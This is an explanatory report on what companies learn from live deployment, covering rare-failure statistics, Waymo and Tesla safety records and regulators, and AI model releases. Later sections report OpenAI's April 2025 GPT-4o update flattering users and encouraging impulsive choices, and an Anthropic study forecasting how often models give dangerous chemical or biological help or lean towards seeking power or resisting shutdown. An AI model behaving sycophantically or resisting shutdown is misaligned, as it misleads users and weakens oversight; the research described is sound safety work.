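For driver assistance, the biggest unanswered question is how the human will behave. An owner driving in shadow mode is steering and watching the road, so the data don't show how well the same person would supervise the software after a month of smooth trips. A company can study some of this without customers, as Volvo's researchers did when they studied drivers' reactions on a test track. But a half-hour experiment cannot fully reproduce months of growing trust, so a company would eventually have to observe some people using the system on real roads.

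Language model developers face a similar gap when a product lets people do something new. OpenAI had plenty of ordinary chats to replay for GPT-5.4, but before Anthropic released its browser extension, it had no comparable record of customers using one, and attackers had not yet had a chance to adapt to its defences. Hired attackers can fill part of that gap, and OpenAI treats deployment simulation as a supplement to such work.

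A company that wants to learn from live use should therefore be able to say which question it could not answer by running the system silently. This is close to van de Poel's first condition. Tesla could have made that case for studying how owners supervise the software. It would have had more difficulty making it for the fault shown in videos from July 2021, in which cars headed towards parked vehicles. Drivers don't normally do that, so if the software had planned to while running silently, its plan would have differed from the driver's actions. Tesla had announced shadow mode almost five years before the videos.

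## How much use it takes to reveal a rare failure

A company that needs to watch people use its product must decide when it has watched long enough. A month without a serious failure is encouraging, but small trials usually miss rare failures. The company can fairly easily calculate what failure rates a clean record rules out, but the record often rules out less than it would hope.

### The rule of three

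Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that no use affects any other. The chance that it gets through *n* uses without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* uses without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

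A clean record over 3,000 robotaxi trips, for example, rules out only faults that appear once in 1,000 trips or more often.

The 95% means that if the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a record with no failures would come up less than one time in 20. The true rate may be far below this limit, or even zero, but a clean record isn't enough to tell. Only more use without a failure will lower the limit.

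### Miles without a death

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to automated cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

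Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles by then without a death. By the rule of three, that ruled out only death rates more than about 200 times the rate for human drivers.

The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. If people do die, the company has to estimate a death rate, and with *x* deaths the margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate. A margin of 20% therefore requires 96 deaths, and at the human death rate the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

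Proving an improvement takes even more driving. If the cars really had a death rate 20% below the human one, a trial of about 5 billion miles would have a 50% chance of showing it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 11 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so showing an improvement in their rates would take less driving.

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
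|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no worse than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These figures are optimistic in one respect, because they are calculated as if the human rate were known and fixed. Many crashes go unreported, and the human death rate fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

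Small improvements take the most miles to prove. Showing that self-driving cars had cut deaths by 5% would take 215 billion miles. Large improvements take far fewer, which is why Waymo can already make a strong case that its cars reduce injuries. Its 271 million miles are close to the first figure in the table, but would meet that test only if nobody had died in a crash involving its cars. Musk's guess in 2016 that regulators would want 6 billion miles looks reasonable by this standard. Tesla's customers have now driven about 6.5 billion miles with its software, but they were supervising it, so their record measures the combined safety of the driver and the software.

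### A failure once in ten million conversations

Chatbots accumulate use much faster than cars do. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 10 million conversations. In a trial of 1 million, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. The developer will most likely see nothing, and can then conclude from the rule of three only that the failure happens less than about three times in a million conversations. If it releases the model and people hold a billion conversations, it should expect 100 failures.

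To have a 95% chance of seeing this failure at least once, the developer would need about 30 million conversations. That is more than 20 times the number OpenAI used in its deployment simulation.

Wide release therefore finds failures that tests miss, but only once they have happened to somebody. The developer also has to notice them. If it recognises only one failure in ten, about ten people on average will have experienced the fault by the time the developer knows it exists, and more will experience it before it is fixed. A hundred failures in a billion conversations would be a very good record if they were invented search results, but a disaster if each one helped someone carry out a violent attack.

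### What breaks the arithmetic

Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City, University of London, defended RAND's reasoning in an email discussion that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strigini thought the conclusion was right for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident. But he pointed out that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor its pattern of use changes, which is not true of a product under development.

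If a company updates its driving software every month, the miles driven in January are evidence about a version that no car is running in June. The company can reasonably argue that the June version is better, but its case then depends on that argument as well as on the miles. Counting only the miles driven since the latest update would be stricter, but no version would ever drive far enough to reveal a rare failure.

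Uses of a system are also not independent of each other. A million miles on dry suburban roads are repetitive, so they reveal less than a million miles of varied driving. Failures can also come in clusters. Once one person posts a way round a chatbot's safeguards, thousands of others may try it, and the developer may go from seeing no failures to seeing hundreds within a few hours.

The third problem is that a company may face a great many different rare situations. Koopman (2018) illustrates this with two imaginary cars that each drive a billion miles in testing and meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles.

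| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| What a billion miles of testing reveals | Nearly every kind, about ten times each | About 1% of the kinds, mostly once each |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix everything they saw | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

Both cars have about 1,000 surprises during the test, and their crash statistics look the same. The engineers can repair Car A. If they fix all 1,000 problems they saw in Car B, another 99,000 remain, and the car is only 1% better. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, in which very rare events are so numerous that together they make up much of the risk. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that a heavy tail could defeat a development process of driving, failing and fixing. He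 thinks it would help to generalise from each surprise to a wider class of unusual situations, and to build cars that cope with things nobody has foreseen.

Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail" in his slides, and nobody knows how closely real roads resemble Car B's. A company could get some idea from its own records. If most of its serious failures resemble earlier ones, its cars are probably closer to Car A. If nearly every failure is new, more driving and fixing will bring little improvement, and the company should be wary of presenting a long list of repairs as progress.

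### Using a safe record to justify a limited next step

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the driving record. Engineers usually also know something about a car's safety from its design, simulations and private tests before it goes on public roads. With Bayesian statistics, they can use this knowledge to assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then revise those probabilities as the car is driven more miles. But optimistic starting probabilities will make the result more optimistic, and when failures are rare, the starting probabilities can affect the result more than the driving record does.

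*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer makes one limited statement about the system, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with that statement.

Suppose an engineer is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and specifies nothing else. In the least favourable case consistent with this, there is a 90% chance that the car's rate is exactly a tenth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it is just above the human rate, where a bad car would be hardest to detect. If *h* is the human death rate per mile, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver start at 9 to 1, and after *n* miles without a death they are 9 × e^(0.9*hn*). They reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, after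 about 76 million miles, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. An engineer who was only 50% confident at the start would need about 300 million.

These numbers are only an illustration, but they agree with what Zhao and colleagues found. Earlier knowledge can save much of the driving if the car's design gives good reason to expect safety, but far less if it doesn't.

Strigini, Peter Bishop and colleagues have used similar reasoning for the more modest purpose of deciding whether a car is likely to get through the next stage of use. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that the car has no fault capable of causing a certain kind of accident, and the car has driven some distance without one. There may still be a fault, but one that caused accidents often would probably have done so already, and one that caused them extremely rarely would probably stay hidden during the next stage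 too. They therefore assume the rate in between that makes an accident in the next stage most likely.

| Length of the next stage | Worst-case chance of an accident during it |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the distance driven so far | 0.4% |
| The same distance again | 2.6% |
| Ten times the distance | 7% |

Without any record, the chance could be as high as 10%. A clean record therefore gives good support for a slightly larger trial but little for a much larger one. Each stage that goes well adds to the record, so the next stage can be longer. This is probably the best mathematical argument for a staged rollout, and it also suggests how fast to widen one. If a company goes from a few thousand users to several million in a day, its success with the first few thousand offers little reassurance.

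The method still needs a defensible starting figure, and someone who wants to release a product will be tempted to choose a high one. Researchers have made some progress with the other problems. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work on tests that may not be independent, as well as a paper by Bishop, Strigini and a colleague on how far safe driving before an update supports claims about the improved car. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied models of gradually improving software to 51 months of Waymo's test data. But using one version's record to support claims about the next requires some reason to believe that the new version is no more dangerous, and updates can introduce faults.

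### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Language model developers, unlike carmakers, can repeat exactly the same situation hundreds of times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, use this repetition in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that have not yet appeared.

A model's answers vary, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Someone who tries the request a single time will almost certainly see a refusal and won't learn that the model sometimes complies. Jones and colleagues estimate each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the bad behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the model's probability of giving a particular answer.

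Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests most likely to cause a failure, and a larger set of requests will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues convert each request's probability of failure, *p*, into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores often rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in their test set and extend it to larger numbers of requests. From 1,000 requests, for example, they can use the gap between the top 1% and the top 0.1% to predict the worst request in 100,000.

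To test the method, researchers asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared it with the results for up to 90,000 requests or, for some measures, up to 500,000 simulated requests. They extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000.

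Across all settings, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. In forecasts of misuse from 900 requests to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler statistical method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. This matters because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

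Their calculation of total risk also showed that a model can be dangerous at scale even if no single request works reliably. If each of a million requests has a one in a million chance of producing harmful instructions, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

The researchers then tried to predict whether instructions from businesses that build products on a model, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, might lead the model to seek power or resist shutdown. These forecasts were also fairly accurate, but the questions were multiple choice, and a model may behave differently when it can act freely.

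An estimate accurate to "within a factor of ten" would still be useful to a developer who otherwise has only a test with no failures and the rule of three. The bigger concern is how far the line continues beyond the test data. Jones and colleagues write that models answer billions of requests a day, about a million times as many as their largest test sets. They expect the method to work at that scale, but checking would have been far too expensive. They also drew their test requests and simulated deployment from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

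The method might work best during a rollout. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as real requests come in and using it to estimate how much longer a release can continue at low risk. A developer could then pause before the first failure.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In September they began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

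Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was designed to avoid blocking certain vehicles, including buses. A version dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After this change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring.

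The 100 million miles driven before August could not have revealed this fault, because the earlier software did not have it. The first known case came within about a week of the new version's wide release, after perhaps two million miles. Between 25 September and 14 November, Waymo received 12 citations for the fault, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a 50,000-mile test of the kind California requires would have had about a 4% chance of producing a citation.

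A test aimed at school buses would have needed far less driving. Every American driver learns to stop for them, so Waymo didn't need a fleet to discover that the situation exists. The fault appeared only in certain circumstances, so one staged encounter might have missed it. But Waymo had recordings of its cars meeting school buses, and could have replayed many of them with the new version to see whether the car moved off too soon. Waymo may have done something like this and still missed the fault.

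Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By the rule of three, it then needed about 3.5 million miles without a citation, or nearly two weeks of driving, to show that the rate had fallen at all. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reported that Austin's schools counted another violation on 1 December. Four days later, Waymo said it believed its fixes were sufficient and refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

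The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote worker, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) notes that five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo's repair could not have prevented the Waymo car's violation, because the violation had a different cause.

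In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The blog Bot Mutiny (2026) reports that the agency has not reached a conclusion and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Waymo knew of no collisions from the original fault.

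Waymo also reported in May 2026 that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). According to NHTSA, Waymo issued another recall that year because its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed, and it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a repair. On 30 November it announced two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision.

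An experienced driving instructor could have named nearly all the situations on this list in advance, and closed lanes caused trouble repeatedly. Waymo's public failures are therefore weak evidence that only a huge fleet can discover what might go wrong, even though the recalls look at first like a heavy tail because each concerns a different unusual event. They are better evidence that a company can know about a situation without knowing whether its latest software handles it.

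### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars stopping at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

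The cars already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But sometimes a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that the workers fell behind. Stanford CIS, which quotes Waymo's explanation, also points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so one car's failure made the next more likely. The confirmation process dated from Waymo's early deployment, according to IoT Insider.

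An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly a queue can build up. Suppose 20 workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If 100 cars each send a request every five minutes, the workers receive 20 requests a minute and nobody waits long. If 500 cars do the same, the workers receive 100 requests a minute, and the queue grows by 60 every minute until the power returns or the cars stop sending requests.

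More miles would not have revealed this problem while the fleet was small, because the problem did not yet exist. A power cut in Waymo's first year in the city would have produced a handful of requests, and the company might have taken the good result as evidence that its process worked. Some failures depend on how many cars are on the road at once, so a clean record at one stage of a rollout is weak evidence that the next will be safe. The rule of three does not account for this.

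Waymo could still have found the weakness without a real power cut. Companies that run websites routinely send their own systems large numbers of artificial requests to see when they slow down, and Waymo could have tested its remote workers the same way. Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of dealing with unusual situations but says the industry needs to take its effectiveness seriously, which Waymo could have started to do with such a test.

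Just over six months later, Waymo cars were part of another traffic jam during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, which, unlike the power cut, were scheduled in advance. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic chaos* (2026).

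## Whether companies read and report field data correctly

Driving past the same hazard thousands of times doesn't make a fleet safer unless someone at the company notices the problem in the records and fixes it. Tesla left out this step when it wrote on X that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and concluded that "FSD can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". The US regulator NHTSA quotes the post in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter asking Tesla whether this and 14 other public statements are accurate.

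### Tesla's evidence to European regulators

Tesla made a more careful case when it wanted European approval. Its *Article 39*, named after an EU rule on technology that existing standards don't cover, reports that owners worldwide have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with the software. It compares their collisions with those of people manually driving Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. A collision is "major" if it sets off an airbag or a similar restraint.

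| Type of road | Major collisions with FSD | FSD, per million miles | Manual, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial road | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local street | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

The figures cover about 1.9 billion miles that North American customers drove with the software between January and October 2025. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, spent several months checking the data with Tesla, including whether Tesla had correctly recorded when the software was in use. So the counts are probably fairly reliable, but it is harder to say how much of the difference comes from the software.

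Tesla admits that it cannot currently sort its fleet data by traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers may choose to use the software when conditions are easy. It tells regulators to read the results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment", which is a much more cautious claim than any in its posts on X.

The distortion Tesla describes is a selection effect, which arises when the cases a company records differ systematically from those it wants to know about. Tesla's figures show how large this effect can be. Customers drove 63% of their FSD miles on highways, where serious collisions are least common, but only 46% of their manual miles. If Tesla had pooled all roads, the collision rate with FSD would have looked 61% lower than with manual driving. Adjusting the FSD miles to match the manual mix of roads reduces the difference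 to 48%.

Tesla avoids that mistake by reporting each type of road separately, but it can't do the same for weather. Suppose drivers have one collision per million miles in clear weather and three in bad weather, and the software makes no difference. If owners drive 90% of their FSD miles in clear weather but only 70% of their manual miles, they have 1.2 collisions per million miles with FSD and 1.6 without it, so the software appears to prevent a quarter of collisions.

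Weather alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as Tesla's. But several such effects could add up, and the cars may differ too. The FSD figures come only from cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group seems to include older models. Tesla made a better comparison in its study of lane changes, where it limited both groups to Hardware 4 cars whose owners had turned FSD on. It could presumably do the same for collisions.

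Tesla also reports 71–90% fewer major collisions outside highways for cars using its driving software than for its earliest cars, which have no active safety features. It considers the early cars the fairest stand-in for the average vehicle because they are about as old. But the difference includes the effects of a decade of other improvements to the car, such as automatic braking, which also works when a person is driving.

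Tesla reads its trends rather generously. It warns that changes between years mean little unless they are statistically significant, then says the rate of major collisions with FSD fell on every type of road except highways. Only the fall on urban collectors was significant by Tesla's own test. Arterial roads had 10 collisions in 2024 and 29 in 2025, over nearly five times the distance, and the apparent 40% fall in the rate could easily be chance. When the highway rate rose by 17%, Tesla correctly pointed out that the rise could be chance.

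### The driver's share of the record

Owners were supervising throughout, so they could be responsible for much of the result. Suppose that unsupervised software would crash 50 times in a million miles, and its owners prevent 49 of those crashes. If people driving without the software crash twice over the same distance, the company can truthfully say that driving with it is 50% safer, even though the software alone would crash 25 times as often as people do.

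Tesla argues that its software shouldn't be judged only by how well it carries out manoeuvres, because driver monitoring and driver education also help make it safe. That is reasonable when a regulator is deciding whether to approve supervised software. But it also means Tesla can't use this record to show that its cars are ready for the unsupervised driving it has promised for 2027.

The result also depends on how Tesla assigns each collision. It counts FSD as in use if the software was active at any point in the five seconds before the crash. If a driver sees trouble coming, takes over and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual. NHTSA uses 30 seconds in its general reporting rules and 15 in its July letter. With a longer period, Tesla would attribute some crashes to the software that it had nothing to do with, but the choice could matter a good deal. There were 382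 major collisions in the FSD group and 12,668 in the manual one. Moving 100 from the manual group to the FSD group would raise the software's rate by about a quarter and lower the manual rate by less than 1%.

Some of Tesla's other measures are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Automatic emergency braking came on 73–84% less often with FSD in North America, which Tesla takes as a sign of fewer near misses. That may be right, but the braking system and the driving software rely on the same cameras, so both might miss a car hidden by glare, and emergency braking would not come on. Tesla also argues that drivers are attentive, since only 2.5% of the software's lane changes came within seven seconds of a warning to the driver. But that 2.5% was 13 million lane changes in two months, and Tesla decides how inattentive a driver has to be before the warning appears.

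Tesla's European tests avoid some of these problems, because trained staff drove the cars and intervened as little as they could. The cars covered 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributes to the software. However, at the rate for manually driven Teslas in North America, that distance would produce fewer than 0.5 major collisions on average. On local streets, the European cars needed emergency braking 37 times in about 54,000 miles, a slightly higher rate than for customers driving manually.

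RDW approved the software in April 2026 and may have had good answers to all these questions. But Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the regulator sealed its safety review as a commercial secret at Tesla's request. Outsiders can therefore see Tesla's argument but not how RDW weighed it.

### The US investigations

While Tesla was presenting this evidence in Europe, NHTSA was running three investigations into the same software and into how Tesla reports its crashes.

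| Subject | Opened | Cars covered | What NHTSA has counted | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low visibility | October 2024 | 3.2 million | 9 crashes, one of them fatal, with 6 more under review in March 2026 | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Traffic violations | October 2025 | 2.9 million | 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured | Preliminary evaluation |
| Late crash reports | August 2025 | Not applicable | "Numerous" reports, several months late or more | Audit |

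*Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (Condon, 2026) reports that all three investigations were open in early September 2026. NHTSA does not seem to have closed any of them since. The low-visibility investigation has gone furthest, reaching an engineering analysis. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, though the analysis can also end without one.

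Nine crashes are very few for software that people have used for billions of miles, and they don't contradict Tesla's averages. But a fault that appears only in certain conditions can go unnoticed in an average. Tesla's fleet data cannot be sorted by weather or lighting, so they cannot show whether the software does worse than a person in fog or low sun, which is what NHTSA wants to know.

### What NHTSA found about Tesla's fix

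Tesla's cars have software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which this software failed to detect glare or airborne dust, or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more such crashes, and in each of these the driving software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

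Low sun, like the school buses that Waymo's cars drove past, is a familiar hazard. Tesla knew enough about its cameras' limits to build the warning system when it began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that some Tesla engineers had advised against removing radar.

One of the crashes killed a pedestrian on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the warning system the next day. The timing suggests that having to write a report prompted more action than the crash did, though NHTSA doesn't say that the report led to the update, and Tesla may already have been studying the problem.

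Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. It probably would not have changed the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so the agency could not judge whether the update worked.

In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of the information an outsider would need. It wants the software version in every relevant crash, the time between the last warning and the impact, and the number of crashes Tesla expected the update to prevent, along with the number it did prevent. It also asks why Tesla changed one warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and it wants to see any testing behind that decision. There could be a sensible reason, since drivers learn to ignore alarms that go off too often. NHTSA also asks about an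 internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", but the letter does not describe its contents. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August.

NHTSA's count may be too low. Tesla said that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with the software in use, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The same problem could also affect the European evidence, which depends on identifying these crashes. RDW's audit may have dealt with it, but outsiders can't tell without seeing RDW's review.

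### Red lights and late reports

Field data worked somewhat better in the investigation of traffic violations. Most of the incidents involve cars going through red lights or into oncoming lanes. Several happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Tesla could act because a repeated failure in one place is easy to find and test, but its action there doesn't show that the software now handles similar junctions elsewhere.

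Of the 58 incidents, 44 came from complaints that people sent to NHTSA. Tesla does not have to report when one of its cars runs a red light without crashing. Complaints are good evidence that a problem exists but a poor guide to how often it happens, because most drivers never write to a regulator and some misremember whether the software was on. Tesla has the full records and could give a much better estimate, but Electrek reports that the company obtained several extensions of its deadline for handing over data.

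The audit of late reports concerns crashes that Tesla did have to report, generally within one or five days of learning of them under the rules at the time. NHTSA (2025) found that many reports arrived months after the crash, some in a single batch. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. That explanation is plausible, since a batch of late reports looks more like a technical fault than an attempt to hide individual crashes. But a company whose systems take months to send crash records to the regulator may also be slow to get them to its own engineers.

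### What redacted crash records hide

When Tesla does report a crash, the public learns very little about it. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counts nearly 4,000 Tesla reports, about 85% of the industry's total for driver assistance. Lambert acknowledges that this share doesn't show that Teslas are more dangerous, because their owners probably use such systems far more than other drivers do. Tesla redacts the description of the crash in 99.9% of its reports. It also withholds the software version and whether the system was meant for that road. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions.

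Without the software version, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can check whether a fault disappeared after an update, so outsiders cannot test the main claim of iterative deployment, that each release is safer because of what the company learned from the last. Readers also cannot tell whether the car or the driver did something wrong without the description of the incident.

Journalists have tried to fill in the missing details by matching the time and place in each report with local news. Popa writes that two of the crashes they identified happened in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each, a Tesla with driver assistance on had stopped in a live freeway lane, other vehicles hit it, and its driver died. Both reports give the car's speed as zero, but the reason it stopped is withheld. The software may have braked for no reason, or it may have stopped because the driver was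 unresponsive, which it is designed to do. The two explanations would require quite different repairs. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further matches in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

A record that driver assistance was "engaged" does not show who was at fault. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Those details helped Tesla. The company redacts nearly everything in its reports, which protects any commercial secrets in them but also leaves people to assume the worst about crashes its software may not have caused.

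### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI misread its data on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, despite having plenty of it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased people at the expense of being honest or useful. It praised poor ideas and could fuel someone's anger or encourage an impulsive decision. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, and users soon posted examples of the sycophancy. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of the 27th and began restoring the previous version the next day.

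*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, explains what went wrong. Before release, the update did well in offline evaluations, in which the model answers prepared questions, and in A/B tests, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so the company had to choose between good test results and the testers' vague impression. It relied on the test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

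The problem began in training, where developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the effect of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that an honest answer to someone's business plan gets 8 points on the main score and 5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. The honest answer wins on the main score alone, but if the two scores count equally, the flattering one wins by 15 points to 13. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody asked for it.

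The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this because it measured something very similar to the new training score. A model trained to win users' approval tends to do well on a test of approval. Approval is still useful for judging whether an answer was clear or a joke was funny, but it is a poor measure of safety when the harm comes later or when users like an answer for the same reason it harms them. For example, someone told that their plan to stop taking medication is brave may well press the thumbs-up.

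OpenAI had reason to expect this. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, had found that people sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one, and that training on human preferences could encourage sycophancy.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to stop a release. It promised to act on testers' judgement about such problems even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try models early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The commitment to act on testers' doubts is probably the most important, because there may be no test for the next problem. It is also the easiest to abandon under pressure, since outsiders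 cannot see how many doubts the company overruled.

The episode gives some support to both sides of the argument about learning from customers. Public use exposed the fault within days. But a few employees had already noticed something by talking to the model, and OpenAI could have taken those employees seriously without releasing the update to millions of people.

### What companies have to report

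OpenAI chose to publish its explanation. The main reporting rules for cars and AI models let companies decide whether to disclose much of this kind of information.

| | NHTSA's crash-reporting order | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Crashes with automation active in the last 30 seconds, if serious enough (for example, a death, hospital treatment or an airbag deployment) | "Critical safety incidents", such as a death from loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Serious incidents involving the most capable models, such as deaths, serious harm to health, major security breaches or disruption of critical infrastructure |
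| To whom | NHTSA | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How quickly | Generally five days for serious crashes | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | A record of each crash, with up to three fields blacked out | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 | No incident reports as a matter of course |

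NHTSA's order is the most open of the three, even with Tesla's redactions. Anyone can download the records, so journalists were able to match them with news stories. The order permits Tesla's redactions because it lets companies claim confidentiality for the crash description, the software version and the intended operating area. NHTSA narrowed the order in 2025, and companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only consequence is that a vehicle was towed.

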